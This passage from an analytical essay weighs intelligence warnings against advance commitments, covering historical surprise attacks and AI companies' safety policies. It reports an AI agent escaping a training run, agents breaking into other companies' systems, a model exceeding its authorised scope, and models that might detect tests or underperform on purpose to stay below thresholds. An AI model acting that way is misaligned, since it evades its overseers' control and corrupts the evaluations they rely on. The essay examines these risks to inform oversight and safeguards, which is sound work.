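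Warnings about elections followed a similar course. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including false content made with AI, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. This was Meta's own count and covered only what the fact-checkers found, but it suggests that the most alarming predictions for 2024 were wrong.

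#### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI's abilities. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need radiologists.

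Many recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned predictions from professional forecasters, which he checked a year later in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best AI score on a set of difficult mathematics problems to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In another tournament in 2022, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

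Recent forecasters have often underestimated what AI would be able to do, while several people who put a date on a particular harm expected it too soon. A leader who treats these two kinds of prediction as one record could draw the wrong lesson from either. A failed prediction about election misinformation is weak evidence against a warning about cyberattacks, and rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that an AI system will escape human control.

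#### Sceptics and suspicion of the companies

The sceptics were still making their case in 2026, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, published "Misplaced panic over AI progress". Marcus has often pointed out, fairly, that AI systems make basic mistakes their developers did not expect. But sceptics also have a track record to consider. In March 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning, the method behind current AI, was "hitting a wall", and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

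Predicting no catastrophe this year is also easy to get right, as it was for the blue parrot. Sceptics deserve more credit when they predict a specific limit and later models fail to overcome it.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival companies of stoking fear to win regulation that would hurt open competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Sacks's accusation says more about whether leaders would listen, because he was one of the people a warning would have to persuade.

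One way to judge whether a company's warning is sincere is to look at what the company sacrifices. An announcement may bring free publicity, but delaying a profitable model or pausing training is a sacrifice. The test isn't perfect, since a company may hold back a model for commercial reasons and describe the delay as caution.

The problem gets worse as more people issue warnings. If five independent sources each have a 20% chance of raising a false alarm in a quiet year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 67%. With dozens of companies, academics and campaigners making predictions, somebody will nearly always have been wrong recently. A leader who remembers only that "they" have been wrong before, instead of keeping a separate record for each source, will learn very little from the next alarm.

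The AI incidents of 2026 were partly near misses, because the break-ins apparently did limited damage. An official could see them as evidence that existing defences are good enough, or that the next agent might do much worse. Australia's government ordered a review after the Medicare breach, so at least that near miss did not lead to complacency.

### How warners could limit the damage

Stating a probability has the best experimental support, from LeClerc and Joslyn's work. An analyst who gives an attack a 17% chance has not made a false prediction if no attack comes. Words are a poor substitute. Grabo reports that even people who have long discussed the same evidence understand "probably" and "might" quite differently. However, she notes considerable resistance to precise figures in fast-moving crises. A figure may seem more certain than the evidence allows, and a leader who wants to do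 nothing can use a low one as an excuse.

A stricter standard for sounding the alarm would reduce false alarms, but the service would miss more dangers. Suppose the stricter standard cuts the false alarm rate in quiet years from 20% to 10% and the detection rate from 80% to 60%. About 24% of alarms would then be right, up from 17%, but the service would miss two of the century's five dangers instead of one. Leaders would have to act on 40% of alarms, up from 30%, to respond to as many dangers as before. Simmons and Sutter likewise concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms. A stricter standard makes more sense when an alarm automatically sets off an expensive response.

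Those who issue warnings can also use several levels of alarm, so that weak evidence calls only for a minor precaution. But people may get used to the middle levels. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism. It never fell below yellow, the third level, and the government abandoned it in 2011.

When a warning seems to have failed, the people who gave it can explain what they expected and what happened instead. After the May 1973 warning, Israeli intelligence could have asked whether Egypt had postponed an attack. Such a review takes time, may embarrass the people who gave the warning, and can reveal secret sources to an enemy. Similarly, an AI company that explains how its model broke into a network risks teaching criminals to do the same.

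Independent testers could reduce suspicion of the companies' own reports. They would need access to unreleased models, which would give more people a chance to leak or steal them. Thorough testing could also delay a release. The testers would have to be independent in practice, because one who relies on a single company for money or access may be no more believable than the company.

Finally, a warner can recommend a response that will still be useful if the danger does not come. Israel kept the ammunition, trained crews and forward camp from Blue-White, and used them five months later. An AI company that isolates its test systems after a false alarm will be better protected against a real escape. Slowing development has less lasting benefit unless the company uses the time to improve its safeguards. Without those improvements, a false alarm that leads to a slowdown will be harder to defend.

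## Can commitments made in advance replace the decision to heed a warning?

Roberta Wohlstetter ended her book on Pearl Harbor by advising planners that nothing, not even codebreaking, would ever bring certainty about an enemy, and that "our plans must work without it." Six decades later, Copple came to a similar conclusion about American military plans. Many people below the top ranks in Washington still expect an unmistakable warning in time to make final preparations. Copple thinks planners should instead use ambiguous evidence, such as how ready an enemy is to start a war.

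A leader with such a plan still has to find ambiguous evidence convincing when the warning comes. Advance commitments can avoid this, but some replace much more of the warning process than others.

### Four forms of advance commitment

A permanent posture is a defence that stays in place whether or not anyone expects an attack, such as a garrison or a computer network with no connection to the internet. It removes three of Mahnken's four steps, because nobody has to notice the danger, interpret the evidence or decide to respond. People still have to choose a suitable defence, keep paying for it through years without an attack, and use it properly when one comes.

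An automatic trigger sets off a response when a measurement crosses a stated threshold, so it works only if someone takes the measurement. The leader no longer decides whether to respond. Most of the interpretation moves to the people who set the threshold, who must work out beforehand what the danger will look like.

With a default response, an alarm starts the response automatically, and a leader can cancel it. The leader still has to decide whether to cancel, but hesitating now leaves the response running instead of delaying it. Early on 7 October 2023, Israeli officers agreed to meet again in the morning. Under such a rule, the border troops would have been on alert while the officers waited.

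A leader can also delegate authority in advance, so that someone closer to the evidence can act without asking permission. The destroyer *Ward* sank a Japanese submarine off Pearl Harbor on the morning of the raid because its captain already had orders to attack unidentified submarines in those waters. But he had no power to put the whole fleet on alert.

| Form | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
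|---|---|---|
| Permanent posture | Observation, interpretation and the decision to respond | Leaders prepare for the wrong danger, or stop paying |
| Automatic trigger | The decision, and most interpretation at the time | The line is in the wrong place, or a false alarm crosses it |
| Default response | The need for a leader's approval | The leader cancels a response to a real danger |
| Delegated authority | The delay in reaching the top | The delegate misjudges, or has too little power |

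The invented century shows when each form is worth having. It has five dangers, four of which the services detect, and nineteen false alarms. Suppose an unanswered danger causes a loss of 100 and a response prevents all of it. Suppose also that leaders respond to 30% of alarms when they must approve each response, and to 60% when a response goes ahead unless they cancel it. The table gives the total cost of responses and losses over the century, first if a response costs 2 and then if it costs 30. A permanent posture costs the same amount every year.

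| Arrangement | Total if a response costs 2 | Total if a response costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 500 | 500 |
| Leaders approve each response | 394 | 587 |
| Default response that leaders may cancel | 288 | 674 |
| Automatic trigger | 146 | 790 |
| Permanent posture | 200 | 3,000 |

The automatic trigger does best if the response is cheap. If the response is expensive, the ranking reverses, because the trigger responds to every false alarm. A delegate who acted on 60% of alarms would produce the same totals as the default response. A permanent posture would beat the automatic trigger if it cost less than about 1.5 a year, partly because it also works against the danger the services miss.

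### The Golan Heights and the 48 hours

In early October 1973 Israel raised the number of its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177, although its military intelligence expected no war. Wickman (2001), an American major writing in *Armor* magazine, traces the decision to Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Israel's Northern Command. Hofi had worried for some time about the Syrian armour gathering opposite him and told Moshe Dayan, who let units of the 7th Armoured Brigade move up from the reserve in southern Israel.

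The Golan reinforcement was not strictly an advance commitment, because Dayan acted on an alarm that Hofi had raised. But neither man had to believe that war was coming, since the decision rested on what the Syrians could do. Gat thinks armies should always ask what would happen if a dangerous enemy attacked without any precise warning. The reinforcement prepared for such an attack late, while a permanent defensive posture would have been in place all along.

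The extra tanks were only just enough. The Syrians planned to take the whole Golan by the evening of 7 October, and they did break through. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Reversal of fortunes*, when Moshe Peled was bringing a reserve division north that day, Hofi told him to form a line along the Jordan River, inside Israel proper, which implied that Hofi expected to lose the Golan. Even so, Gat thinks the extra tanks helped to save it.

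Israel's plans against Egypt instead assumed 48 hours' notice. The call-up was well prepared, but somebody had to start it, and Marwan's message left far less time. Gat adds that even on the last day, the army kept its tanks back from their forward positions by the canal until it was too late, because it feared Egypt would mistake the move for preparations to attack. Tanks already in those positions would not have raised that fear, because nobody would have had to move them during the crisis.

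Keeping the whole reserve mobilised was never practical, but some permanent measures take little effort. When Hamas attacked at about 6:30 one morning in October 2023, the units around Gaza were not holding even the standard "alert at dawn", in which soldiers stand ready at first light.

### The danger of responding automatically

By 1914 the armies of continental Europe had planned their responses down to the railway timetables. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising, so each day of Russian preparation made the German plan less likely to work. The plan also required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising, so Germany could hardly mobilise and then wait. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany demanded that it stop, and on 1 August mobilised and declared war on Russia.

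On the same day, Kaiser Wilhelm II heard a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war. He asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia alone. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The general staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern campaign the year before. The commitment had left the Kaiser with the same response whether Germany faced both France and Russia or only Russia.

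Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor blamed them for the war. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argued that the leaders understood what mobilisation would bring and chose it anyway. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July and ordered it again the next day. If Trachtenberg is right, the plans were more like defaults than automatic triggers, though they were very risky to cancel because a country that paused would fall behind its enemies.

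Nuclear false alarms made the case against automatic response much clearer. In November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data simulating one had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft left without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made displays show constantly changing numbers of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines.

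The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors the report was a mistake. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

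Neither country launched anything, because people decided whether to act on the alarm. A rule requiring a launch whenever the computer displays showed an attack would have started a nuclear war by mistake. However, the Americans did have smaller automatic responses, such as starting the bombers' engines. This saved time if the attack was real and did little harm if it was not, though the Soviet Union might have misread it. So even in nuclear war, where a false alarm could do the most damage, planners committed in advance to the early, reversible steps and left the final decision to the president.

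### Aid that arrives before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have tried triggers where a false alarm does little harm. Before the 2020 monsoon, the United Nations' emergency fund agreed to release money for Bangladesh if forecasts for the Jamuna River showed a high enough chance of severe flooding. A forecast in early July prompted the agencies to get ready, and another about a week later triggered the release of roughly $5 million. The World Food Programme sent more than 20,000 households about $53 each by mobile phone, mostly before the flood reached its peak.

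Ashley Pople and colleagues evaluated the payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). They surveyed households about three months after the flood and compared those that had received the money with similar households the programme had not reached. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They also lost fewer assets, took on less costly debt and reported eating better afterwards.

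The agencies did not choose recipients at random, so recipients may have differed from the comparison group in other ways. The main comparison was also with households that got nothing, so it mostly measures the benefit of receiving money, not of receiving it early. But the commitment itself worked, in that the money went out when the forecast crossed the threshold, without a new appeal to donors.

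The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a much worse trigger. The Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017. Investors earned high interest, but would lose some or all of their money to poor countries if an outbreak met the conditions in the contract. A coronavirus outbreak had to have lasted at least twelve weeks and killed at least 250 people, including at least 20 in a second country, and the number of cases had to be still growing.

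Covid-19 met the conditions in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization described it as a pandemic. The bonds and some related contracts then paid about $196 million to 64 countries. They had paid nothing during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. More than 2,000 people died in that epidemic, but too few of the deaths were in other countries to meet the conditions.

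The bonds could pay out without any official believing a warning about Covid-19, but officials also could not make them pay sooner. The designers had set strict conditions, partly to protect investors from paying for small outbreaks. They had faced the same choice as an intelligence service deciding when to issue a warning, and by requiring near certainty they delayed the response.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

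AI companies began making commitments of this kind in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

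Part of the policy worked. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards with the model Claude Opus 4, not because it had established that the model could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, but because it could no longer rule this out. Eight days earlier, however, it had narrowed the third level's requirements so that they no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not mainly depend on theft.

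The pledge to pause lasted until 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved its strongest safeguards against theft into the recommendations.

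Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. A company that wants to carry on could nearly always say that the evidence is not clear enough.

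Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, are less critical than one might expect. They point out that the pledge always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a later one let it do so if another developer was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

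Williams and Freund think it is better to admit such constraints than to retain a pledge nobody will honour. They also welcome the regular risk reports Anthropic now publishes. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may follow. A company that broke a pledge to pause would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Releasing a model after publishing a report that found its risk too high would probably attract less attention.

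The thresholds have changed too. The previous policy required Anthropic to explain how it had made the risks acceptable if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy by 8 July 2026. Rules constrain a company only weakly if it can rewrite them several times a year, though frequent revision does not prove that the company is weakening them, since knowledge of AI changes quickly.

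Anthropic has kept some of its smaller promises. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, ahead of a published target of January 2027. The company judged its own success, however, and the goal also served its commercial interests fairly well, so meeting it was a much easier test of its commitments than a pause would be.

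### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, faced a harder test in August 2026. The April 2025 version required adequate safeguards before the release of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also required them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. In cybersecurity, Critical meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

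*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" such capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and paused some of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold and gave the Hugging Face break-in as a separate reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. By then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

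On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, was its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get access within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

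The threshold led to restrictions and a partial pause, but the model still reached the public about four weeks after the first announcement. This outcome is consistent with the framework if OpenAI's new safeguards were good enough for a Critical model, but OpenAI made that judgment itself while it was rewriting the rules.

The commitment probably had some effect. OpenAI had a published definition to measure Astra against, and it declared the threshold met even though this was bound to slow the model down and attract attention. It might have been less open if the framework had reliably meant a long halt. Williams and Freund describe this perverse incentive at Anthropic. Companies may be more honest about whether a threshold has been met if the consequences are milder.

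### Pauses that no rule required

The most costly restraint of 2026 came largely from decisions made at the time. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training run. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model failed to meet the company's general safety standards, but OpenAI had not published a rule specifying in advance what result would stop a release.

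Anthropic made a similar decision in November, when it delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but Mathur does not mention this.

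Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls these steps voluntary. He still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

These decisions are some evidence against the idea that leaders heed warnings about AI only when a rule binds them. OpenAI's leaders acted after their own agents had broken into other companies' systems, much as Israel's leaders believed the warning of 12 October 1973 after the surprise attack of 6 October. Anthropic's delay may also have cost it less than it seemed to. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on news of the delay. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and neither company has shown that it would pause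 for long while a rival moved ahead.

A decision made freely is also easy to reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made parts of their response more durable. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now believes frontier models should train with no live internet access. This permanent precaution should help to contain an escaping agent even if nobody notices it. A model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release, so the default is to stop unless somebody can justify going on. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in its own AI research.

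Automatic triggers suit some of these dangers well. If California's allegations are right, an automatic stop would have ended the training run of 20 September about two hours sooner. Stopping one run for a few hours does little harm and is reversible, so a system that did it at every alarm would be worth having even if most alarms were false. The same argument doesn't support halting a company's whole research programme at every alarm, which would be much more disruptive.

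### Disbelief about the trigger

The main objection to all triggers is that they still leave room for disbelief. A leader who would have doubted the warning can instead doubt that anyone has met the condition for responding. If the evidence that someone has met it is too strong to dispute, the leader can rewrite the condition.

Israel's "conception" in 1973 was that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft and Scud missiles. This worked like an unwritten trigger for mobilising the army, and Egypt attacked without meeting it. A formal rule to mobilise only once Egypt had those weapons would have made the surprise worse.

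The company under pressure to release an AI model usually also runs the tests on it. Anthropic acknowledges that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. A model that deliberately did badly on a test could score below the company's own threshold without anyone at the company having lied.

Published, measurable thresholds make it harder to dispute whether a model has crossed one. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide thresholds beyond which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared standards. Under such standards, a cautious developer would not fall behind. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of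 how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, describes the problems with OpenAI's proposed limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies. The scores also don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without exceeding the limit. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

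A threshold can also be precise but wrong, as those in the pandemic bonds were. Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in 2024 partly for this reason, arguing that they might miss new dangers or be too strict. It now asks whether someone can make a strong argument that a model is safe. This is more flexible, but someone must again judge whether the argument is convincing.

Outside auditors could be that judge. An auditor does not lose sales when a model is late, so it has less reason to find that the threshold has not been reached. Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders check each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but the policy requires them to review its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund say the company is still largely "grading its own homework". Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access much like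 an employee's. They can see more, but that access does not give them the power to stop a model. Amodei's proposed legislation would let regulators block a release, or even training inside a company, when they judged the risk unacceptable.

Regulators can misjudge warnings too. An official deciding whether an argument for safety is good enough is in much the same position as any leader receiving a warning, though with different incentives. Auditors are therefore better at correcting for a company's interests than for a mistaken belief shared by the whole field.

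Law can make a rule harder to rewrite. Despite its faults, the pandemic bond contract bound both sides, so investors could not change the conditions when Covid-19 appeared. Anthropic can change its own policy if its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose the change and the company's board approves it. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change within 30 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But a company may still weaken its framework if it explains why, and a $1 million fine is small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

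A leader could also face a personal penalty for cancelling a response. In the earlier example, the leader expects blame for only half the harm, and so waits until the danger is 60% likely instead of 30%. A penalty of 15 for cancelling would lower the leader's threshold to 30%, because at that probability the expected blame of 15 plus the penalty equals the response's cost of 30.

A penalty above 30 would make the leader respond even to an alarm that was certainly false. The powers of 1914 were in a similar position, since each feared that cancelling its mobilisation would let an enemy get ahead. A penalty for cancelling should therefore be large enough to overcome reluctance to respond, but not so large that nobody dares to cancel. For an AI company, the penalty might be a public explanation signed by the chief executive and the board, or money that a third party holds and the company forfeits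 if it releases a model after failing its own test.

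## Do the findings favour advance commitments over better intelligence on AI?

The history of surprise attack can seem to support a short argument against spending more on intelligence about AI:

1. Leaders ignore good warnings.
2. Collecting more intelligence will give them more warnings to ignore.
3. Governments and companies should therefore put their money and effort into responses that work whether or not anyone believes a warning.

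The conclusion is right about some cheap responses, but the reasoning depends on a simpler picture of leaders and intelligence than the record supports.

### How well the argument holds up

Leaders do ignore some good warnings, but nobody has shown that they usually do. Even a single attack can provide evidence of both ignored warnings and inadequate intelligence. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that Israeli military intelligence had strategic and tactical warning of the Hamas attack of October 2023, and that it ignored junior analysts and border sentries who repeatedly raised the alarm. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes an investigation that also found large gaps in collection. For years Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders, and its policy was not to actively watch lower-ranking commanders and fighters. Military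 intelligence had no location data even while thousands of Hamas phones and radios were operating inside Israel. Better collection might have persuaded the officers who conferred the night before the attack that more than a limited raid was coming, though it might not have made anyone take the Jericho Wall plan seriously a year earlier.

Dahl's work on precise warnings suggests that leaders are easier to persuade when the evidence is better, and so does the Israeli leadership's reaction to Marwan's message in 1973. More intelligence may therefore do more than add to the number of ignored warnings. Better collection can also spare leaders some false alarms.

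Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They blame "integration lag", where agencies have the evidence but are too slow to combine it and decide what to do. In their example, Australian intelligence analysts had long noticed that China was behaving more aggressively than its diplomacy implied. But in 2017 and 2018 the departments in charge of the relationship struggled to fit this into their plans, and ministers had to make security decisions without timely policy advice. The report draws on its writers' long careers in Australian intelligence, so they may find it easier to blame slow policymaking than poor collection. Still, their diagnosis fits the Australian government's slow handling of OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

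### What each option costs

The invented example shows when bypassing leaders is worthwhile. As before, leaders act on 30% of alarms, an unanswered danger causes a loss of 100 and, for simplicity, a response always prevents that loss. The table gives the expected yearly cost of responses and losses combined, first if each response costs 2 and then if it costs 30.

| Arrangement | Response costs 2 | Response costs 30 |
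|---|---|---|
| No response at all | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Leaders decide | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Leaders decide, with detection raised to 95% | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Leaders decide, with false alarms cut to 5% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Automatic trigger | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| Automatic trigger, with detection raised to 95% | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| Automatic trigger, with false alarms cut to 5% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

The case for advance commitments looks strong if the response costs little. An automatic trigger then saves about 2.5 a year compared with letting leaders decide, while raising detection to 95% and changing nothing else saves only 0.2. If the response costs 30, the same trigger is worse than doing nothing.

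Under the cost-loss rule, the trigger stops paying once a response costs more than about 17, because only about 17% of alarms are right.

Better intelligence widens the range of responses worth committing to in advance. Suppose it cuts false alarms from 20% to 5% of quiet years without missing any more dangers. About 46% of alarms would then be right, and committing in advance would be worthwhile for any response costing up to about 46. That would include a response costing 30, which was not worth committing to before.

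Committing in advance to a cheap automatic response also makes better intelligence more valuable. Raising detection from 80% to 95% saves about 0.7 a year with such a response, over three times as much as it saves when leaders decide whether to respond, because leaders would ignore 70% of the extra alarms.

However, the improvement has to come from better evidence. Under the stricter standard for warnings considered earlier, which also misses more dangers, the trigger would be worthwhile only up to a cost of about 24. These limits also assume that responses always work. If they worked half the time, the original limit of 17 would fall to about 9.

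### What a trigger needs from intelligence

An automatic response does nothing until a person or monitoring system detects the danger. If California's account is right, an automatic stop could have ended OpenAI's training run of 20 September 2026 sooner. It would not have helped in July, when the company's monitoring missed the escape.

Somebody also has to judge technical claims, as players had to in the exercises that Predd and colleagues ran. A government that can't judge these claims has to let the developer decide whether anyone has crossed a threshold.

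Even people who would rather prepare for AI dangers than predict them want more intelligence. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, centres its strategy on resilience but includes intelligence as a separate element. He wants the United States to learn as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, spot misuse and loss of control, and trace attacks to their source. He expects this kind of intelligence to matter more than intelligence on rival armed forces as AI advances.

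#### Could AI do the warning?

If AI tools made warnings nearly perfect, the choice between better intelligence and advance commitments would matter much less. Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that the tools will not do this. He summarises his reasons in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

AI systems often lack important data. Countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, laws and classification rules keep agencies from pooling what they know, and rivals plant false information, which AI makes easier to produce. AI systems also learn from the past. During the Cuban missile crisis, Brenner writes, a political disagreement kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there,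 because the Soviets had never done anything like it. He thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake. Even a better forecast might not have persuaded someone as certain as Zeira was in 1973.

Brenner's more basic objection is that the future isn't settled at the time of the forecast, because governments react to one another's preparations. He also expects competing AI systems to disagree, and thinks surprise would become more likely if all the systems a government used agreed.

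These are good reasons to think that AI will not end surprise, but it could still be useful. In the invented example, a service that cut false alarms to 5% would still miss one danger in five, yet it would make a response costing 30 worth committing to. Brenner accepts that AI may lengthen warning by hours or days. Human analysts also reasoned from precedent when they misjudged Cuba, so this weakness is hardly unique to machines.

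In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no AI system that could consistently predict geopolitical crises. They blamed scarce and inconsistent data about rare events, and the difficulty of modelling what individual leaders will decide. They were more hopeful about using AI to track signs of a coming conflict and to work out what might follow a sudden shock, particularly in places intelligence services rarely watch. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in April 2025, but wars are still rare and leaders still keep secrets. Both obstacles are weaker when a company monitors AI agents on its own computers, because it can record everything they do.

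### Preparing for dangers nobody foresees

Some dangers may give no warning. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper from July, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways nobody imagined, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects the same when companies connect AI agents to supply chains, power grids and financial accounts. Analysts can't warn of a combination of failures that nobody has thought of, so Jackson wants to limit the spread of damage and speed up recovery, as well as try to prevent accidents.

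Many of his measures are mundane. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their money can keep some of it in a separate account the agent can't reach. A company can cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, so that it doesn't buy thousands of parts instead of one. Utilities can maintain manual controls alongside automated ones, though this costs money. Most of these measures work even if no one knows who or what caused an incident.

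Jackson also thinks resilience could make a country more competitive. In his example, the country that loses the race to advanced AI gets the technology later but suffers 5% less from AI accidents, and eventually overtakes the winner. This assumes that the loser gets the same benefits once it has the technology and that neither country's costs change over time. The example shows that a late starter could get ahead this way, but gives little indication of how likely that is. Jackson deliberately leaves out the most extreme dangers, such as human extinction, which a spare bank account would not do much to reduce.

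*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to rivalry between states. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

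Mazarr gives the Cold War reasoning behind such strategies. Neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, because enough weapons would survive for the other to strike back. This also made false alarms less dangerous, since a president who could retaliate after an attack did not have to launch because of a warning alone. Resilience could likewise give leaders time to check a warning about AI before responding drastically.

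Resilience is worth more when leaders are less receptive to warnings. Suppose a permanent protection cuts the loss from an unanswered danger from 100 to 50. If leaders decide on each response, the protection saves 1.9 a year, because most dangers go unanswered. If an automatic trigger is already in place, the protection saves only 0.5, because only the dangers that the intelligence services miss go unanswered.

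Officials may still be reluctant to pay for the protection. Jackson's best answer is that many of the measures are useful anyway, as when stronger biosecurity helps against natural epidemics as well as AI-designed viruses. This does not solve another problem his paper describes, which is that a company may not bother to protect itself if a careless business partner can pass on the damage regardless. Companies would then have to act together, or a government would have to lead them.

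### Can leaders become more receptive?

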